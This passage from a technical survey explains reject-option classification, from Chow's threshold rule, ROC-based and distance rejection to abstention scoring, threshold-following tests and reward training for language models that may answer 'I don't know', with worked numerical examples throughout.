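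Tortorella tested the method on 768 medical records of Pima women, 268 of whom had diabetes. He trained a small neural network on 80% of the records, measured the ROC curve on half of the remainder and tested the rule on the other half, about 77 women in each. In one set of costs, the losses were 200 for a missed case, 100 for a false alarm and 12.5 for a reject, and the gains were 50 for finding a case and 25 for clearing a healthy woman. The ROC curve gave cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.70. Chow's general rule would have put them at about 0.17 and 0.58 if the network's output were treated as the true posterior.

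With Tortorella's cut-offs, the machine rejected 49% of the test cases and reduced the average loss from 7.2 to 4.0. This does not show that the ROC cut-offs beat Chow's, because the comparison was with a machine that never rejects. The cut-offs also depend on a curve measured on only 77 women, and a different 77 could have given noticeably different cut-offs. Small samples also cause irregular dents in measured ROC curves, which Tortorella removed by using the curve's convex hull, the tightest outward-bulging line around it.

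Marrocco, Molinara and Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, compared Chow's rule directly with the ROC-based rule and found Chow's rule inappropriate when the posterior estimates are unreliable. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, likewise say that the two rules are equivalent in theory but that the ROC rule works better on real data. The ROC rule does better because it uses extra labelled data to correct the scores. A designer could also use such data to calibrate the scores and then apply Chow's rule.

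Pietraszek (2005) adapted the ROC method for owners who cannot state their costs fully. The method in *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers Using ROC Analysis* minimises misclassification cost under a cap on the reject rate. A single cap can produce very different reject rates for the two classes. Guan and colleagues found that, on a data set with 335 positives and 3,842 negatives, a 30% cap with equal error costs led the machine to reject 73% of the positives and 27% of the negatives. They proposed a separate cap for each class.

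### Inputs from no known class

Chow's rule can accept an input that belongs to none of the known classes, even when the posteriors for those classes are perfect. In the bell-curve example, let the means be −1 and +1 and the standard deviation 1. An input at 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer mean, so it almost certainly comes from neither class. But its posterior for the upper class is within about 2 billionths of 1, because the posterior only compares the two known classes and the lower one fits even worse. Chow's rule therefore accepts the input at any practical threshold.

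In 1993 Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson added a second kind of rejection for such inputs. They called it distance rejection, and Chow's kind ambiguity rejection. *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) gives the rule for distance rejection, which is to reject an input if its overall probability density under the known classes is below a threshold. In the example, a threshold of 0.001 rejects everything beyond about 4.25 on either side of zero. That includes the input at 10, but only about 6 in 10,000 genuine inputs. *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) describes a version that uses the average distance to the nearest training samples instead of a density estimate.

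Boatas and colleagues applied distance rejection to cars' catalytic converters. They had measurements from a fresh converter and from one so worn that emissions reached the legal limit, but ageing more converters on a test bench was too expensive. A converter of intermediate age could therefore resemble neither sample. The researchers defined two regions for unfamiliar readings: one where the converter was probably still good, and one where it was probably even worse than the worn sample. They had not yet measured how often the system would raise false alarms on the road.

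The density threshold is harder to justify than Chow's threshold, which follows from costs. It also depends on the scale of measurement. If a designer replaces a measurement with its logarithm, the posteriors stay the same, but different inputs may have the lowest density. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the optimal rule for the ideal case in which the designer also knows the distribution of outside inputs. The rule computes a weighted sum of the chance of misclassification and the ratio of the input's density among outside inputs to its density among known ones, and rejects the input if the sum is too high. A plain density threshold is equivalent to using only the ratio and assuming that outside inputs are equally likely everywhere.

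Ignoring inputs from outside the training distribution can make Chow's rule fail completely. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) constructs a case in which the optimal rule rejects every input and Chow's rule accepts them all. *The interaction between classification and rejection performance* (2006) warns that tuning a classifier to separate the known classes can make it worse at rejecting unknown ones.

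### Returning several classes

Chow's rule can also discard useful information. If the posteriors are 0.48 for "four", 0.47 for "nine" and 0.05 for "seven", the machine rejects the character, even though the probability that it is a four or a nine is 0.95. *The optimum class-selective rejection rule* (Ha, 1997) instead lets the machine return a set of likely classes, and counts an error only if the true class is missing from the set. The tradeoff is then between the error rate and the average number of classes returned.

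Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and each class in the answer adds a loss of t. Adding a class lowers the chance of error by that class's posterior, so it reduces the expected loss if the posterior exceeds t. The optimal rule returns every class whose posterior exceeds t, or the single most likely class if none does. With t = 0.1, the answer in the example is "four or nine". No rule with the same average number of classes makes fewer errors. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012) point out in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules* that a threshold above one half always produces a single class, because two posteriors cannot both exceed it.

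This proof, like Chow's, assumes that the true posteriors are known. In *Comparison of class-selective rejection rules for OCR*, Ha (1997) tested the rule on handwritten digits from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, using posteriors estimated by a neural network. The rule still outperformed two heuristic rules.

The rule can nevertheless give odd answers. At t = 0.3, three equally likely classes each have a posterior of 0.33, so the rule returns all three. Four equally likely classes each have 0.25, so it returns only one, although the input is more ambiguous. Returning one class is still correct under Ha's losses, because each further class would add 0.3 to the loss and lower the chance of error by only 0.25. Le Capitaine and Frélicot trace such counterintuitive results to the requirement that posteriors add up to 1, and report that Horiuchi proposed comparing the gaps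 between successive posteriors instead.

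## From 2006 to 2026: learned rejection and language models that may decline to answer

Estimated posteriors are never exact, so the plug-in rule can have a higher expected loss than Chow's rule with the true posteriors. Herbei and Wegkamp (2006), in *Classification with Reject Option*, studied this difference, called the excess risk, for two classes. They proved that it depends on how accurate the estimates are and on how many inputs have a posterior near the threshold.

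### What an inaccurate estimate costs

Suppose an error has a loss of 1, a reject 0.1 and a correct answer 0, so that t = 0.1. An input's largest posterior is 0.88, but the machine estimates it as 0.92. Chow's rule would reject the input, for a loss of 0.1. The plug-in rule accepts it, for an expected loss of 0.12. The mistake adds only 0.02 to the expected loss, which is the distance between the true posterior and the threshold of 0.9.

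If no estimate is off by more than δ, the plug-in rule can go wrong only on inputs within δ of the threshold, and each mistake costs at most δ. Therefore

excess risk ≤ δ × (share of inputs whose largest posterior is within δ of 1 − t)

In the bell-curve example with s = 2 and t = 0.1, about 26% of inputs have a largest posterior between 0.85 and 0.95. Estimates accurate to within 0.05 therefore add at most 0.013 to the minimum expected loss of 0.070. Making the estimates twice as accurate also halves the share of inputs close enough to the threshold to be decided wrongly, so the bound falls to about a quarter, or 0.003. In general, if the share of inputs within δ of the threshold shrinks like δ^α, the bound shrinks like δ^(1+α). Herbei and Wegkamp also add a term for how often estimates are far off.

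### Learning the decision without the probabilities

This guarantee helps only if the estimates are good, and large neural networks often produce poor ones. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that Chow's rule depends only on which class is most likely and whether its posterior exceeds 1 − t, so the exact posteriors aren't needed. If t = 0.2, the decision is the same whether the posterior is 0.88 or 0.96.

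Their method trains a yes-or-no classifier for each class, with different losses for a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no". With t = 0.2, the losses for the "four" classifier are 0.8 for a wrong "yes" and 0.2 for a wrong "no". If the posterior of "four" is P, the expected loss is 0.8 × (1 − P) for "yes" and 0.2 × P for "no", so "yes" has the lower expected loss exactly when P is above 0.8. The machine outputs the character whose classifier says "yes" and rejects the input if every classifier says "no". If the classifiers are ideal, at most one says "yes", because two posteriors cannot both exceed 0.8.

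Minimising the number of mistakes directly takes too much computation, so designers train classifiers on a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. Many earlier methods needed a surrogate from which the posteriors could be recovered. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that their method works with any surrogate that is sound for ordinary classification. Some of these surrogates don't allow the posteriors to be recovered but can do better when some training labels are wrong.

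However, each set of classifiers works for only one value of t. If the costs change, the owner has to train a new set, whereas good posterior estimates work for every threshold. A single set also gives the reject rate at only one threshold, but Chow's method of calculating error rates from reject rates needs it at many.

### Three goals, one ordering

Designers can also have different goals. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* compares three:

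- the least expected cost, given the cost of a reject
- the greatest coverage, given a cap on the selective error
- the least selective error, given a required coverage

All three goals lead to the same strategy. The machine picks the class with the smallest expected loss for each input, ranks the inputs by that loss and accepts them starting from the lowest. As in Chow's 1957 proof, this works because replacing accepted inputs with the same number of rejected inputs that have a smaller expected loss improves a rule under any of the goals.

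The goals differ only in where the machine stops accepting. Under the cost goal, it stops when the expected loss of the next input reaches the reject cost. Under the coverage goal, it stops when it has accepted enough inputs. Under the error cap, it stops when the average loss of the accepted inputs reaches the cap. At that point, the next input's chance of error is well above the cap. In the bell-curve example, a 5% cap on selective error allows t = 0.14, at which the machine accepts 57% of inputs. Setting t to 0.05 would also satisfy the cap, but the machine would accept only 33%.

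Random rejection is never necessary under the cost goal, because accepting an input exactly at the threshold costs the same as rejecting it. The other two goals may require the machine to accept only some of the tied inputs. In Chow's uniform example, a 5% cap on selective error lets the machine accept 29% of the overlap, which raises coverage from 62.5% to 73.5%. The machine can either choose these inputs at random or accept a fixed slice of the overlap, since every value there has the same chance of error. Randomness is necessary only when the machine cannot distinguish between the tied inputs.

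### A separate cap for each type of error

A low selective error can hide a high error rate in a rare class. Suppose a screening test classifies 900 healthy people and 100 ill people, and misclassifies 5 of the healthy and 40 of the ill. Its selective error is 4.5%, but it misses 40% of the ill people it classifies.

Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, instead cap the selective error within each true class and minimise the number of rejects. They prove that the best rule uses two thresholds on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the observation in class 1 divided by its density in class 2. The machine chooses class 1 if the ratio is above the upper threshold, chooses class 2 if it is below the lower one, and rejects the input if it is in between. It may have to randomise when the ratio equals a threshold.

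The posterior of class 1 rises with the likelihood ratio, so this rule also sets two thresholds on the posterior. With equal error costs, Chow's rule uses the same minimum posterior for accepting either class. Here the minimums can differ. For example, a screening test might use a minimum of 0.6 to call someone ill and 0.99 to call someone healthy. Ranking inputs by their chance of error is then not enough, because the test would accept an "ill" result with a 30% chance of error and reject a "healthy" one with a 5% chance.

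In practice the likelihood ratio is unknown, so Rava and Gang set the thresholds on any trained classifier's score, using separate labelled data. Both caps then hold with a probability that the user chooses in advance, however inaccurate the score is. They tested the method on the COMPAS data, which concern whether criminal defendants reoffend, and capped each type of error at 25%. Over 1,000 random splits, both errors were typically below the cap. A standard method that had to classify everyone kept one type of error below the cap, but the other was well above it.

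### Scoring "I don't know"

A language model can also reject an input by replying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models make up answers partly because most tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores no better than an error. In Chow's terms, these benchmarks penalize a reject as much as an error, so t = 1 and the best strategy is never to reject.

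They propose stating a confidence target p with each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses p/(1 − p) points. If an answer has a probability q of being correct, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × p/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(1 − p)

This is positive exactly when q is greater than p. Chow's cost formula gives the same threshold. Compared with a correct answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + p/(1 − p) = 1/(1 − p) points, so t = 1 − p. A penalty of 1 point corresponds to a target of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. (Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their own formula gives 3.)

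The scoring rule makes it worthwhile to abstain at the right times, but a model can do so only if it has a usable estimate of q and compares it with p. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rate at different targets.

### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, on 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They first measured its confidence in its answers when it could not abstain, and calibrated these values using 1,000 other questions. They then told it to abstain whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

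GPT-4o abstained more often when the threshold was higher and when its confidence was lower, as it should. But it did not compare the two numbers directly. In the fitted model, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was approximately

1.80 × confidence − 97.6, in percentage points

At 80% confidence, this gives a threshold of about 46%, whereas under Chow's rule the model would answer at any threshold up to 80%. A one-point change in confidence affected GPT-4o's decision 1.8 times as much as a one-point change in the threshold, but the large negative constant made GPT-4o too cautious at every confidence level. In the other models tested, the weight on confidence ranged from 0.66 to 1.49.

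One result shows this excess caution without any fitted model. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the best policy at that threshold is to answer every question.

Kumaran and colleagues also showed that confidence causally affects abstention. They shifted the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, along a direction that separated high-confidence answers from low-confidence ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

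Moon found that the threshold had almost no effect on abstention in smaller models. The study tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using an equivalent scoring rule in which abstaining earns p points and an error earns none. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate at p = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same increase lowered the rate by 5.5 points. On 40% of questions, one model abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one.

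The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy cannot fully explain this. Moon also showed the models one of their own answers, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some of the models partly relied on their own view of the answer instead of the stated probability, so the test does not perfectly isolate how they compare a probability with the threshold.

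These models are far smaller than the leading ones. Moon reports that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at p = 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than a model that always abstains. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is following the rule. A test has to vary the threshold and check which questions the model stops answering.

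### Training a model to follow the threshold

An obvious remedy is to train a model with the scoring rule as its reward, but an early attempt produced a model that ignored the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) traced the failure to a common step in reinforcement learning, which is training that makes high-reward responses more likely. The algorithm samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

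Suppose four of eight responses are errors and four are abstentions, which earn 0. An error earns −1 at p = 0.5 and −9 at p = 0.9. Subtracting the group's mean reward gives −0.5 and +0.5 at p = 0.5, and −4.5 and +4.5 at p = 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation turns both pairs into −1 and +1, so the model gets the same training signal from either penalty. Only groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions preserve some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

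He and colleagues therefore left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets to stop the largest penalties from dominating. The scaling doesn't change the best decision, because it multiplies all three rewards for a given target by the same number.

The model had 4 billion parameters and was trained on 30,000 questions and tested on eight benchmarks. As the target accuracy p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, its average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A single model can thus learn to respond to the target, but 81% is short of the requested 90%. The shortfall was largest on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts on which the model was right less than 5% of the time when forced to answer.

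Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success with a much smaller training set of 504 questions. They trained Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with rewards of 1 − p for a correct answer, −p for an error and 0 for abstaining. These rewards are Kalai and colleagues' scores multiplied by 1 − p. They did not divide by the standard deviation either, but raising p from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage by only about 2 percentage points. Coverage changed by about as much in a control model whose training reward ignored the requested target. Across 12 training runs, none of the variations they tried gave a consistent improvement.

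### Applying the threshold outside the model

A designer can instead leave the language model unchanged, estimate the probability that each answer is correct, and apply Chow's threshold to that estimate. Terven and colleagues compared two ways to estimate this probability. In the simpler one, they asked the original model whether its answer was true and calibrated the resulting score on 500 labelled questions. In the other, they trained a separate copy of the model, called a selector, to recognise correct answers from 8,000 labelled examples, then calibrated it in the same way.

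On 2,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA, the selector increased average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and reduced the selective error from 23.0% to 14.5%. The kind of improvement depended on p. At p = 0.65, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error was 16.2% instead of 23.0%. At p = 0.85, the simpler method answered only two questions, while the selector answered 20.9% of the 2,000 with an error of 11.3%.

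The selector did better because it ranked the answers better. When Terven and colleagues used the same 8,000 labels only to recalibrate the original score, the results hardly changed. Recalibration changes the point at which the machine starts rejecting, but not the order of the answers. Automatic grading had marked some correct answers as wrong, but the selector's advantage on TriviaQA remained after a partial human review.

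On NQ-Open, a collection of real search questions, the selector still scored slightly worse than always abstaining. Chow's bound shows that its probabilities were wrong on these questions. With accurate probabilities, the selective error cannot exceed 1 − p on average, which is 35% at p = 0.65 and 15% at p = 0.85, but the actual errors were 45.7% and 33.8%. The selector had been calibrated on TriviaQA, and the calibration did not carry over. Moon found the same problem with a threshold calibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, another set of factual questions, where it scored worse than always abstaining at p = 0.75. An external threshold worked much better when calibrated on the same kind of questions. At p = 0.5 it answered 46% of questions with 71% accuracy, whereas the models that Moon had told to answer or reply "I abstain" answered only 7%.

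*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) applies Chow's rule to a system that answers questions about intensive-care records. A language model writes database queries, reads the results and proposes an answer. A separate classifier then uses the transcript of this work to estimate the probability that the answer is correct.

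A wrong answer loses λ points and a correct one earns 1, so the system should deliver an answer if its probability of being correct is at least λ/(1 + λ). For λ = 1, 4 and 9, the thresholds are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The classifier's raw probabilities were overconfident, with an average calibration error of 0.25. Song and colleagues first corrected them with isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from raw scores to observed accuracy. This reduced the calibration error to between 0.03 and 0.07.

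With GPT-4o and λ = 1, the full system reduced coverage from 84% to 55% and raised the accuracy of the answers it gave from 54% to 69%. The average score rose from 0.08 to 0.24. Refusing every question would have scored 0.03, because the database cannot answer some of the benchmark's questions and refusing those earns a point. Most of the gain came from Chow's rule, and a little from a separate check for unanswerable questions.

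At λ = 9, GPT-4o scored −3.02 without the added checks and 0.03 with them. The score rose because the system refused to answer almost everything. Only three answers in the test had an estimated probability above 0.9. In practice, the rule implies that a hospital that weighs errors this heavily should not use GPT-4o for this task.
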